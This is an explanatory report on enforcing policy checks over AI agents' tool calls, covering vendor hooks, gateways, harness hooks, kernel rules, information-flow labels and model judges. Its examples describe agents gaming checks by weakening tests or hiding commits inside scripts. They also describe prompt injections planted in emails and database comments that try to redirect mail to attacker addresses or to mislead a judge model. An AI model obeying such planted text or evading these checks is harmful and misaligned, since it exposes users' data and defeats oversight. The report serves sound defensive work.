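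Errico's specification asks five things of the vendor:

- The vendor calls the customer's policy service before each tool runs, and waits. A notification that goes out while the tool is already running doesn't qualify.
- The verdict binds the agent. The vendor must support all five of Errico's verdicts.
- The request contains enough to decide on, which means at least the tool, the operation, the parameters, the user's identity and a session identifier.
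- The customer can export records of the actions for its own audits.
- The customer can choose what happens when its policy service is slow or down, and refusal must be among the choices.

The specification is inconsistent about modes that let calls through unevaluated. Its conformance rules forbid them, but its vendor section seems to allow one as long as the customer can turn it off.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents that run on Microsoft's infrastructure, comes fairly close to this design. Before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends a request to a policy service at a web address the customer has chosen. In Microsoft's sample request, the user has asked the agent to email a customer, John Doe, and an earlier tool has supplied his address. The pending call has the right address in the `to` field but also includes `hacker@evil.com` as a blind copy. The policy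 service replies with a block and a reason, and the email isn't sent.

The request contains much of the information that an ordinary gateway lacks. It includes the user's message and the proposed arguments, and can also include recent conversation, earlier tool results and the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. A rule could therefore compare the blind copy with what the user asked for. However, all this data goes to whoever runs the policy service, and Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process it in another region.

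| Errico's requirement | Copilot Studio |
|---|---|
| A hook that runs before any effect | Yes, but Copilot Studio skips it for its older "classic" agents |
| Five binding verdicts | Allow or block only |
| Enough context | More than the minimum, though some of it is optional |
| Exported records | Logs for administrators, and the policy service can keep each request it receives |
| Refusal on timeout | Available as a setting, but the default is to allow |

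The policy service must respond in less than one second, which is enough time to compare an address with a list but not to ask a person. The most cautious response it can give is therefore to block the call. According to Microsoft, the agent then stops and tells the user that their message is blocked. In Claude Code, by contrast, the model receives the refusal and can try something else. Stopping the agent prevents it from looking for a way around the rule, but also ends any legitimate work in progress.

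Sources conflict on what happens after that second. Microsoft's guide for developers states that the agent treats a missing response as approval and runs the tool. The guide for administrators describes a setting that blocks the query when the service fails or answers late, but also notes that the agent goes ahead after one second anyway. Pangea, whose security product plugs into this hook, writes that Copilot Studio applies whatever the administrator has configured. An organisation that depends on the setting should test it with a deliberately slow service. If the agent goes ahead regardless of the setting, or if nobody changes the default, agents will keep running tools without this check during an outage at the policy service.

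Pangea also warns that its product can remove sensitive data from text but can't change a call through Copilot Studio's hook. A customer who sets up a rule to remove data gets a report of the problem, but the call still goes through unaltered.

Several companies sell ready-made policy services for this hook, but not all of them use the context it provides. Zenity lists the conversation, earlier tool results and the agent's reasoning among the data it analyses. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that its product examines only the tool's name and inputs, although Copilot Studio sends the rest of the context too. Such a product could recognise a suspicious address but couldn't tell whether the user had asked for it. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives administrators a phrase that should always trigger a block,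 so they can confirm the connection works. As of February 2026, Microsoft's guide to the hook labelled it a preview, not meant for production use.

AWS offers a way to avoid the problem. *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) describes a service in which Amazon chooses and runs the tools on its own servers, but reaches them through the customer's gateway. Any policy engine attached to that gateway should then apply to the calls, even though the customer doesn't run the loop.

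Vendors have little reason to build hooks until customers ask for them, and customers find it hard to ask without a standard to cite. Errico hopes the specification will become that standard, but it doesn't yet define a message format, so a policy service written for Copilot Studio wouldn't work with another vendor's hook. If a vendor offers no hook, a customer can still put checks in front of the tools it owns. For example, a hosted agent that queries the customer's sales database has to call the customer's server, which can refuse the call. The customer can't block calls this way when the vendor supplies the tool, such as the agent's web browser.

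A hook also requires more trust than a gateway does. The customer writes the rules, but the vendor's code, which the customer can't inspect, controls when the rules are checked and whether the result is enforced. Errico recommends writing the requirements into the contract.

### Is a gateway the wrong place for some controls?

Some engineers think organisations expect too much of gateways. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that production systems also need enforcement beyond the gateway, at the earliest control points that can be trusted. It proposes separate layers for safe execution, management infrastructure, outbound connections and the integrity of tool descriptions.

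The toolkit's documented gaps support the argument that a gateway can act too late. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent finds a confidential personnel document through a permitted search and summarises it in a permitted Slack message. A pattern search at the gateway may not recognise the document because the model has already reworded it. Restricting access to the document would have kept it out of the conversation. In another example, an agent receives a mail credential for one task and still holds it during the next task, when an attacker could use it. A short-lived credential would limit the damage even if the gateway's rules were wrong.

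A gateway also covers only the calls that someone has routed through it, and agents that can run shell commands can act without going through it.

A gateway requires no changes to the agent's code, and AWS stresses that security and compliance teams can change the rules without touching that code. A company with fifty agents built by different teams might need months to add a check inside each one, and would have to repeat some of that work whenever a team changed its framework. It can point them all at a gateway much sooner. A gateway therefore reduces the work of adding checks, but the objection about coverage remains. Errico accepts this, and recommends adding checks inside the agent where a rule depends on the user's request, and another in the operating system to catch what the others miss.

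## How do checks inside the agent software and the operating system work?

A check in the harness can use the conversation that led to each call. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no access to the conversation, but it can stop a command inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

### Permission rules and modes

Claude Code checks each tool call against permission rules before running it. According to Anthropic, written instructions in a prompt or a `CLAUDE.md` file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

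The permission mode determines how much the harness approves without asking. In Anthropic's Manual mode, a person reviews every action. Other modes approve file edits automatically, pass some calls to a classifier, or refuse any call not approved in advance. The most permissive mode, `bypassPermissions`, approves almost everything.

A developer tired of approval prompts may well choose `bypassPermissions` mode, so the order of the checks matters. The software applies deny rules and runs hooks before it checks the mode. Anthropic states that deny rules block a tool even in `bypassPermissions`. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's refusal also holds in every mode, but its approval can't override a deny rule. An organisation can therefore use hooks to make the permission rules stricter, but not looser.

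### One hook, from call to verdict

Anthropic's documentation includes an example hook that blocks destructive shell commands. Suppose the agent wants to clear up after building some software and asks to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Anthropic describes what happens in five steps:

1. The harness reaches the point just before a tool runs, and prepares a description of the call for any hooks registered there.
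2. It compares the tool's name with the name in the hook's settings. Both are `Bash`, the shell tool, so the hook applies. A call to the mail tool would skip it.
3. It checks a narrower condition, that the command begins with `rm`. If the agent had asked to run `npm test`, the hook's script would never start.
4. The script reads the full command and searches it for the text `rm -rf`. It finds a match and returns a denial with a short reason.
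5. The harness blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

If the hook's script finds no match, it exits without a decision. This doesn't count as approval, so the call still goes through the ordinary permission checks.

The script is a demonstration, and its rule is easy to get around. `rm -fr` does the same thing but doesn't contain the text the script searches for. Anthropic also describes the condition in step 3 as best-effort, and recommends permission rules over hooks for firmly prohibiting an action.

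An organisation could apply the same mechanism to the sales email. Claude Code includes the server's name in each MCP tool's name, so the hook would need to match a name like `mcp__mail__send_email`. A small mistake in this name can disable the check. `mcp__mail` matches no tool, and if the mail server came with a plugin, its tools would have longer names that `mcp__mail__send_email` wouldn't match. A hook can also send the call to a web address instead of running a local script, so a company could use one policy service for both its gateway and its harness.

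By default, a broken hook doesn't block the tool call. If the script crashes, takes too long or isn't at the path given in the settings, the call continues to the ordinary permission checks. The same happens if the script exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, unless it also returns a valid denial. To block the call by exit code alone, the script has to exit with code 2. Recent versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that makes a failed hook block the call. Anthropic suggests testing it with the script missing by asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which the harness should refuse.

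Users can switch off hooks stored in their own settings or a project's settings, but not hooks that an administrator has put in the organisation's managed settings. A rule that the organisation depends on therefore belongs in the managed settings.

### What the harness knows

A hook in the harness can use information that a gateway usually lacks. Anthropic says a hook receives the session identifier, along with the tool's name and arguments. An unofficial copy of the hooks reference at jaan.to also lists the location of the session's transcript. A separate hook runs whenever the user submits a prompt, before the model processes it. An organisation could use that hook to save the employee's request, then compare later tool calls in the same session with that request. Because the hook saves the request before the model reads any tool results, instructions planted in those results can't alter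 the saved copy unless the agent can write to where it is stored.

This information matters when an agent gradually does more than the user asked. In one of Errico's examples, a user wants help preparing for a meeting with a client. The agent looks up the client and searches related emails, one of which mentions a competitor's prices. It then searches for data on the competitor and opens confidential strategy documents. Nobody has attacked the agent, it has a plausible reason for each step, and the user may have permission to read the documents. A check would need the original request to recognise that opening those documents goes far beyond it.

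### Wrappers around tools

Developers who build their own agents can put the check in a wrapper, a function that the agent calls in place of the real tool. A simple wrapper for the mail tool might look like this:

```
def checked_send_email(to, subject, body):
    if policy.allows("send_email", to, session):
        return send_email(to, subject, body)
    return "Refused: this recipient is not approved."
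```

The real `send_email` function runs only if the policy allows it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness designed around the same separation, in which the model proposes actions and the application that hosts the agent authorises them. The paper states that the design offers no formal safety guarantees.

Wrappers work only if developers apply them to every tool. Errico warns that an agent may reach a tool through unwrapped code, or use a tool added after the original integration. Errico therefore rates checks in the harness as easier to bypass than a gateway, provided the network sends all tool traffic through the gateway.

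Wrappers and approval functions also depend on the framework, the library that runs the agent's steps. If a check requires a person's approval, the framework has to hold the action until the person answers.

### Do frameworks hold an action while they wait?

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks and found a gap in all five that can ask for approval before an action. The gap appears when an agent does several things in one step. Suppose an agent is about to merge a software change, which needs approval, and email customers about it. The framework pauses the merge but still sends the email. If the person then rejects the merge, customers have already received the announcement. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

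Khan's basic tests used small workflows without a language model. Each placed an approval request and an action side by side, and Khan recorded when the action took effect. The action took effect during the pause for approval in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, in LlamaIndex Workflows, in Microsoft Agent Framework and in the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

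To find out which actions still run while a workflow waits for approval, Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval because they came after it on the same path.

Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks (a clean-up, a transfer and the removal of a departing user). Each model ran each task 100 times. Khan counted a leak when the sensitive action took effect during the pause, then repeated the runs with a repair called SoundGate.

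| Model | Leaks without the repair | Leaks with SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 (18%) | 0 of 1,200 |

Leak rates differ between models because some models more often request a sensitive action and a harmless one, such as a lookup, in the same turn. Whenever a model did so, the sensitive action leaked. GPT-4o's leak rate was similar in two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs in LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 in the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

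These rates are a poor guide to how often approvals fail in practice, because Khan chose three tasks that tend to trigger the problem, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The test workflow also put the approval request and the sensitive action on separate branches, an arrangement that had already leaked in Khan's random workflows. A developer who places the approval directly before the action, on the same branch, should avoid this failure.

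Models may also trigger it less often in ordinary work. In the 431 turns Khan examined from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, the models mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a sensitive call also contained a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o combined two changes in nine of its batches. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that consisted of two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. The risk therefore depends heavily on the task. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

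The frameworks' other stop functions had problems as well:

- **Resuming after approval:** Both versions of LangGraph rerun the interrupted part of the workflow from its beginning, so an action placed before the approval request happens twice. The other three frameworks that Khan tested for this didn't repeat the action.
- **Cancelling a run:** In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.
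- **Timeouts:** In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, an action could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action had finished. The OpenAI SDK refuses to attach its timeout to a tool that it can't interrupt.

These results show that a rejected or cancelled action may still have happened. An organisation that relies on a framework's approval function should test it with two actions in the same step as well as with one.

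### Moving the decision out of the framework

SoundGate is a separate program that each tool's wrapper must call before the tool acts. The request identifies the run and the specific action, and indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate blocks the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released the same action. It holds actions that still need approval and releases the rest. The framework can keep running its branches in parallel, but a wrapped action has no effect until SoundGate releases it.

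Khan argues that frameworks could also fix the problem themselves, either by not running actions in parallel when one needs approval or by building in a similar check just before each action takes effect. But a company can add an external program without waiting for several frameworks to change.

The person who reported zero leaks in 1,200 runs designed both the tests and the repair, and the result applies only to actions that pass through a wrapper. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it runs unchecked. Khan therefore has the operating system block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to SoundGate. An unwrapped tool then fails with a network error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, and somebody will probably notice. Khan adds other operating-system controls for files and for communication between programs on the same machine, which this restriction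 doesn't cover.

### Rules in the kernel

Programs depend on the kernel to open files, start other programs and make network connections. Linux lets an administrator load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to run when these things happen. ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues' enforcement system, uses them to apply rules to an agent and every process the agent starts. A compiler turns each rule into a compact table, which the eBPF programs check at each relevant event.

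One of the paper's examples enforces a common instruction in software projects, that the agent must run the tests before it commits a change. The project uses the Go programming language, whose test command is `go test`. The rule has these parts:

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `source AGENT = exec "claude"` | Put the label AGENT on the process that runs the agent |
| `kill exec "git" "commit"` | End any process that tries to commit a change |
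| `if AGENT` | Apply this only to processes that carry the label |
| `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0` | Make an exception if the tests have run and passed |
| `since write "**/*.go"` | Count only tests run after the latest change to a source file |
| `because ...` | Tell the agent to run the tests before committing |

In a working session, the rule would operate roughly as follows:

1. The agent edits a source file. Any earlier test run no longer counts.
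2. The agent runs the tests and one fails. The test command reports an error, so commits remain forbidden.
3. The agent writes a script that contains `git commit` and runs it. A harness check that examined this call might find only the name of the script. The kernel detects the commit command itself, and the process running it carries the AGENT label because it descends from the agent. ActPlane ends the process and returns the explanation.
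4. The agent corrects the code and runs the tests again. This time they pass.
5. The agent commits the change. If it edits another source file afterwards, it has to repeat the tests before the next commit.

The rule is less strict than the instruction it implements. It appears to accept any successful `go test` command, including one that tests only a small part of the project. An agent could also weaken a failing test until it passes, because the kernel can check whether a command succeeded but not whether the tests are good.

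ActPlane's `kill` option ends the process after the forbidden operation has begun, so git has already started by then. The `block` option refuses the operation before it happens and lets the agent try something else. This makes `block` safer for actions that can't be undone, and Zheng and colleagues use it in a rule that protects a data folder from deletion. A rule can also use `notify`, which only sends the agent a reminder.

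### Following data with labels

ActPlane uses labels to link events that happen at different times. For example, a process that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label. The label then spreads to any process it starts, any file it writes, and any program that reads one of those files. A rule can forbid labelled processes from connecting to the internet, which prevents the agent from copying the passwords to a new file and sending that file.

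The labels track which files and processes may have influenced one another, not what information passed between them. Under this rule, a process that has read the password file can't make a network connection, even to download something unrelated. Labels also persist by default, so a long session can accumulate so many restrictions that ordinary work becomes difficult.

### Explanations and authority

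Operating systems usually refuse an action with a brief error such as "operation not permitted", which gives an agent little idea of what it did wrong. ActPlane records the reason for each refusal in a file, and a hook in the harness passes that reason to the model. In the paper's tests, agents complied much more often after a refusal when they received these explanations. The kernel can enforce the rule without the harness, but it needs the harness to deliver the explanation.

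The explanations are particularly useful because ActPlane lets agents write rules that restrict themselves and the agents they start. An administrator can load the organisation's rules before the agent starts, and the kernel rejects any later change that would weaken them. The rules an agent adds help it follow instructions if it is cooperative, but a compromised agent could leave them out, so only the rules loaded beforehand protect against a compromised agent. Even that protection depends on the agent not having the administrator rights needed to alter the kernel's programs.

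### What the kernel can't tell

The kernel handles every file and connection on the machine but has little information about their purpose. When the agent sends the sales report through a remote mail tool, the kernel detects an encrypted connection to a server, which looks the same whether the report is going to the leadership team or to a stranger. An organisation could label any process that has contacted the sales database and forbid it to contact the mail server. That would prevent a leak of customer data, but it would also block the report the employee asked for.

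Errico concludes that a kernel-level check can't replace one that interprets the request, and that it works best for actions the organisation always forbids. ActPlane shows that the kernel can do somewhat more than Errico's specification suggests, since it can track the order of events and the movement of data. It still can't determine from those events what the user wanted. A rule about git would miss a custom program that does the same job, although the kernel would still detect the files that program wrote. The kernel also can't detect changes inside a remote service.

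The main reason to combine the four positions is that they have different weaknesses. A company that controls its own machines could use the harness to supply the employee's request, a gateway to check the recipient, and the kernel to block connections that bypass the gateway. A company using a hosted agent may have only the vendor's hook.

| Position | What the check can observe | Who must cooperate | How it can fail |
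|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The full call and its result, but not the user's request unless the harness sends it | Whoever controls the network and the agent's tool settings | Calls that take another route go unchecked; if the gateway stops, the tools behind it become unavailable |
| Harness | The call, the user's request, the conversation and the session | The agent's developers and the makers of the framework | Tools without a wrapper go unchecked; a framework may run other actions during a pause; a broken hook may let the call continue |
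| Kernel | Files, processes and connections, including those inside scripts, but not the purpose of an action | Whoever administers the machine | Equivalent actions may not match the rule; broad rules block legitimate work; effects inside remote services are invisible |
| Vendor hook | Whatever the vendor chooses to send | The vendor | The vendor may skip the hook for some agents, or run the tool if the customer's policy service answers too late |

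## How does a check decide whether to allow a call?

A check can decide whether to allow a call by comparing it with fixed rules, tracking what the agent has already read, using a language model to judge the call, or combining these methods. The methods differ most on calls that look harmless individually.

### Fixed rules

The simplest kind of rule uses only the tool, the arguments and the caller's identity. Cedar is an open-source language for writing such rules. A Cedar rule for the sales report might look like this, with invented names:

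```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"report-agent",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  context.to == "leadership@company.example"
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets specify who may take which action on which resource. Here `resource` has no condition, so the rule covers any mail server. The `when` clause reads the recipient from the call. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, so it also blocks an email to an outside partner. The same call always gets the same decision, and anyone who can read the rule can predict it.

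The rule has a gap if the mail tool accepts `cc` or `bcc`, because the agent could address the report to the leadership team and copy in a stranger. Adding `unless { context has cc || context has bcc }` would close the gap, but somebody has to know that those fields exist.

A bigger problem is that one fixed rule has to suit every task the agent performs. If the agent writes to the leadership team today and to a supplier tomorrow, the rule has to allow both every day, even when nobody has asked the agent to write to the supplier.

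### A new set of rules for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by having a model write rules for each task and revise them as the agent works. The rules are still fixed conditions on tool names and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows a single call, a search for that email.
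2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that also allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. These rules allow more than before, so they need approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
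4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. If the model is fooled and proposes allowing `send_email`, the change needs approval again. Without approval, Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than the model, to decide whether a proposed change loosens the rules. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any case could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Progent's solver compares the old and new rules, so a misled model can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

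For the sales report, the first policy could allow a query of the sales table and an email to the leadership team. If a comment in the database contained an instruction to send a copy elsewhere, the agent would need approval to add the new address.

This protection depends heavily on the approver. Progent can send requests to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, but approving them all removes the protection. A person may also struggle to tell the requests in steps 2 and 4 apart, because both come from text in an email. But only 6% of updates needed approval in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions.

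*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hand-written policies remain error-prone and because malicious tool results could cause an update that relaxes the rules. The solver largely addresses the second problem if someone reviews the requests, but not the first, because a rule that was too broad from the start never triggers a request. In the Slack example, between steps 2 and 3, the agent could apparently message anyone.

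### Two permitted actions that add up to a breach

Suppose the sales agent's ordinary work includes querying the customer table and emailing partners, so the company has to allow both. A breach then occurs when the agent emails a partner customer data that it got from a query. Like Anderson's access table, a rule that checks each call separately doesn't record that the data moved from the query to the email.

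Errico's remedy is the session context, which the check updates after each action:

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}

Here *a* is the action, *o* is its output, and *δ* stands for signals derived from them, such as the sensitivity of the data. One of Errico's sample rules blocks an email to an address outside the company if the session's context includes personal data, but not if the agent has read only quarterly totals.

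A rule that uses the session's history in this way is called stateful. Cedar doesn't keep this history, but other software could keep it and pass it to Cedar in the `context` field. So Errico lists Cedar as a possible engine, provided the rules can take the session into account.

Errico uses context to sort actions into four classes. The examples below apply them to the sales agent.

| Class | Verdict without context | What the context shows | Final verdict | Example |
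|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | Makes no difference | Deny | The agent tries to delete the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | The action conflicts with the request | Deny | The employee asked for a report to leadership, but the agent emails customer records to a partner |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | The action matches the request | Allow, or ask a person | Outside emails are normally blocked, but the employee asked the agent to send the totals to a named partner |
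| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | Too little evidence, or conflicting evidence | Defer | The employee asked the agent to send the report to "the usual people", and past reports went to different lists |

Persuasion can't change the verdict on a forbidden action. If deleting the database is forbidden, the check blocks it even when an attacker writes that the chief executive urgently needs it done. The other classes are harder to implement because the verdict depends on whether an action matches what the employee meant. Errico proposes measuring semantic distance, or how far an action has drifted from the original request. A rule could compare this number with a threshold, but the software that calculates it would have to interpret language, so the verdict would be only as reliable as that interpretation.

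### Labels that follow the data

Errico's sample rule restricts outside email for a whole session after one sensitive query. Information-flow control is more precise because its labels follow individual pieces of data, much as ActPlane's labels follow files and processes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the technique to work from 1976. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted it for agents with a system called FIDES.

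FIDES puts two kinds of label on data. A confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the most restrictive label of each kind. A summary of one public table and one secret table is therefore secret.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. Suppose that sales, finance and leadership may read the quarterly totals, while only sales and support may read the customer table. A report based on both tables gets the readers that the two lists have in common:

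{sales, finance, leadership} ∩ {sales, support} = {sales}

A rule that requires every recipient to be on the report's list blocks the emails to both the outside partner and the leadership team. Blocking the email to the leadership team is correct if they shouldn't receive customer data, but it's a false block if the report contains only one harmless total calculated from the customer table.

Integrity labels defend against planted instructions. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to summarise emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The researchers' system, FIDES, labels that email as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address, while untrusted text is in the model's context. It treats every untrusted email this way, so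 it doesn't need to detect the attack.

Applied to everything the agent reads, this rule would stop a lot of ordinary work. If customers can write comments in the sales database, the agent might lose the ability to send email as soon as it reads the table. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted data out of the main model's context. The sales task could work as follows:

1. The database tool returns rows that include untrusted comments. FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the main model only its name, such as `rows1`.
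2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the rows and writes a summary, which goes into another variable, `summary1`.
3. The main model requests an email to the leadership team with `summary1` as the body. It took the recipient from the employee's request and has read nothing untrusted.
4. FIDES checks the labels on the call. If the rules permit the email, it replaces the variable's name with the text and sends it.

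A planted comment could still distort the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient.

Hiding data from the agent works best when the agent can plan its actions without reading the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contains. Sending a summary stored in a variable comes close, but completing today's items on a to-do list doesn't, because the agent has to read the items to know which tools to use. For tasks like this, the separate model can answer limited questions about the hidden text in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

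The check has to enforce a rule that uses the labels. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every planted instruction in AgentDojo, but when policy checks were turned off, practical attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES.

### Following data through shell commands

FIDES can label data easily when tools have known inputs and outputs. Labelling is harder for a shell command because a script can read any file and send it anywhere. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It infers what the command did from its requests to the operating system, then commits the file changes and releases the network requests only if the rules allow them.

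In the paper's example, an agent may upload status reports to GitHub but may not upload a sensitive list of the company's servers.

| Command | Label on the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server list over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command would have to allow both or block both. As in ActPlane, the label also remains if the agent first copies the list through several temporary files.

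Tether also tracks the label on the agent's own context. When the agent reads a sensitive file, its context becomes sensitive, along with anything it writes afterwards. Copying a file without reading it changes only the label on the copy. The agent can therefore copy a sensitive file and still upload an unrelated public one. ActPlane's rule about processes that had read a password file would have blocked that upload.

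Like ActPlane, Tether can't track exactly what information moved. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them. A search through every file in a folder can therefore cause Tether to treat the agent's context as secret, even if the search found nothing. Overestimating data movement in this way caused 17 of Tether's 74 false blocks in tests on 1,590 ordinary coding sessions.

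Labels also can't detect harm that doesn't involve a forbidden movement of data. For example, an agent might insert a malicious change into a program it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other needed a model to inspect the content.

### A model as judge

A second language model can act as a judge. It reads the employee's request, the conversation, the written policy and the pending call, then returns a verdict. If the employee writes "send it to leadership, and to Dana at the partner firm", a judge can probably identify which outside address is acceptable. It can detect that an attachment called "Q3 sales summary" is really a customer list. The organisation doesn't have to translate its policy into code first.

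The disadvantage is that the judge may apply the policy inconsistently. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. They tested this judge with its default instructions, then with Tether's rules and labels added.

| Check | Attacks stopped | Ordinary sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
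| Judge with default instructions | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Judge with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With the rules, the judge blocked less ordinary work than Tether did, but it let more attacks through, partly because it sometimes allowed connections to addresses not on the approved list. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts. A judge's verdict on the same session could also change between runs.

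The comparison favours Tether because it includes only sessions whose actions Tether can model, and because the researchers refined Tether's policy using sessions from the benchmarks. The results suggest that rules are better at enforcing a precise list, but they provide little evidence about how the two compare on attacks that depend on meaning.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness when they compared a model that judged compliance directly with their own system, VeriGuard, which turns a policy into code. Both stopped every attack in a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks under the judge, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard.

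Part of this difference may come from what happens after a violation. VeriGuard reports the broken policy to the agent and prompts it for a new plan. When the researchers had VeriGuard only halt the offending tool call, completion fell to 44.6%, not much better than under the judge. The result is therefore weak evidence that code makes better decisions than a model.

An attacker can also try to mislead the judge. If the judge reads the same email as the agent, an instruction planted in that email can target both, perhaps by claiming that the employee has already approved the transfer. Showing the judge only the employee's request and the pending call removes one route for attack, but the judge then can't detect that the agent copied the recipient's address from a stranger's email.

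### Facts from a model, verdicts from rules

A mixed design can use a model to interpret the text and rules to make the decision. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model only answers predefined questions about a call, each with a fixed set of possible answers. Ordinary software fills in the facts that don't require interpretation, and rules combine all the answers into a verdict.

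For the email to the partner, the process might look like this:

1. Software determines that the call would send data outside and that the task includes permission to use email.
2. A model determines where the recipient's address came from. The possible answers might be the employee, a trusted record or untrusted text.
3. The model answers "untrusted text", because the address came from a comment in the database.
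4. A rule refuses any outgoing message whose recipient came from untrusted text.

ActGov has three layers of rules. The first limits each task to the tools and resources it needs. The second contains prohibitions that apply to every task, such as the one in step 4. The third sets conditions for uncertain cases. For instance, the employee must confirm an address whose origin is unclear.

This design gives an attacker fewer ways to get a harmful call allowed than a judge does. A planted comment claiming that the policy has an exception won't work, because the model doesn't apply the policy. But a comment could still trick the model into recording that the employee supplied the address, and the rules would then allow the email.

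The table shows how simple versions of these methods would judge four emails from the sales agent. The verdicts follow from the methods' designs, not from tests. The fixed rule allows emails only to the leadership address, and the label rule blocks emails that would send customer data outside the company.

| Email | Fixed rule | Label rule | Judge | ActGov's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals to leadership, as requested | Allow | Allow | Probably allow | Allow |
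| Customer records to a partner, because of a planted comment | Deny | Deny | Probably deny | Deny, if the model identifies the source of the address |
| Totals to a partner, as requested | Deny | Allow | Probably allow | Allow, if the model identifies the source of the address |
| Totals to leadership, when the employee asked only for a draft | Allow | Allow | Probably deny | Deny, if the task's permissions exclude email |

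The last email doesn't leak anything, so neither the fixed rule nor the label rule would stop it. A check can detect the mistake only if it takes the employee's request into account.

### From prose to executable rules

Most companies start with a written policy, such as the earlier example that sales figures may go only to the leadership team, rather than with labels or code. Someone has to find the duties in the text, connect each one to particular tools and arguments, and then test and review the result. VeriGuard automates much of this work.

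**Extraction.** VeriGuard gives a model the sentence and a description of the agent. The model writes a policy function in Python and constraints that the function must satisfy. A second step searches the function and the constraints for ambiguities and turns them into questions for the user. In this example, it could ask about the chief executive's assistant. If no user is available, VeriGuard chooses the interpretation that seems most plausible.

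**Mapping.** The function needs inputs that correspond to something in the call. For this policy, it could be very short:

```
def may_send(recipients, has_sales_figures):
    if has_sales_figures:
        return all(r in LEADERSHIP for r in recipients)
    return True
```

The recipients come from the mail tool's arguments. No argument indicates whether the email contains sales figures, so something has to read the body and decide. In Miculicich and colleagues' experiments, a model supplies the function's inputs when the agent runs. VeriGuard therefore also uses both a model and code, even though code makes the final decision.

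VeriGuard generates test cases and revises the function until it passes them or reaches its attempt limit. Useful cases would include a single email to both an approved and an unapproved recipient, and an email without sales figures to a stranger. The organisation should add ordinary tasks from its own records, because rules that suit one set of tasks can fail badly on another. Zhang and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in one benchmark under rules developed for it, but 10.0% under rules developed for a different benchmark.

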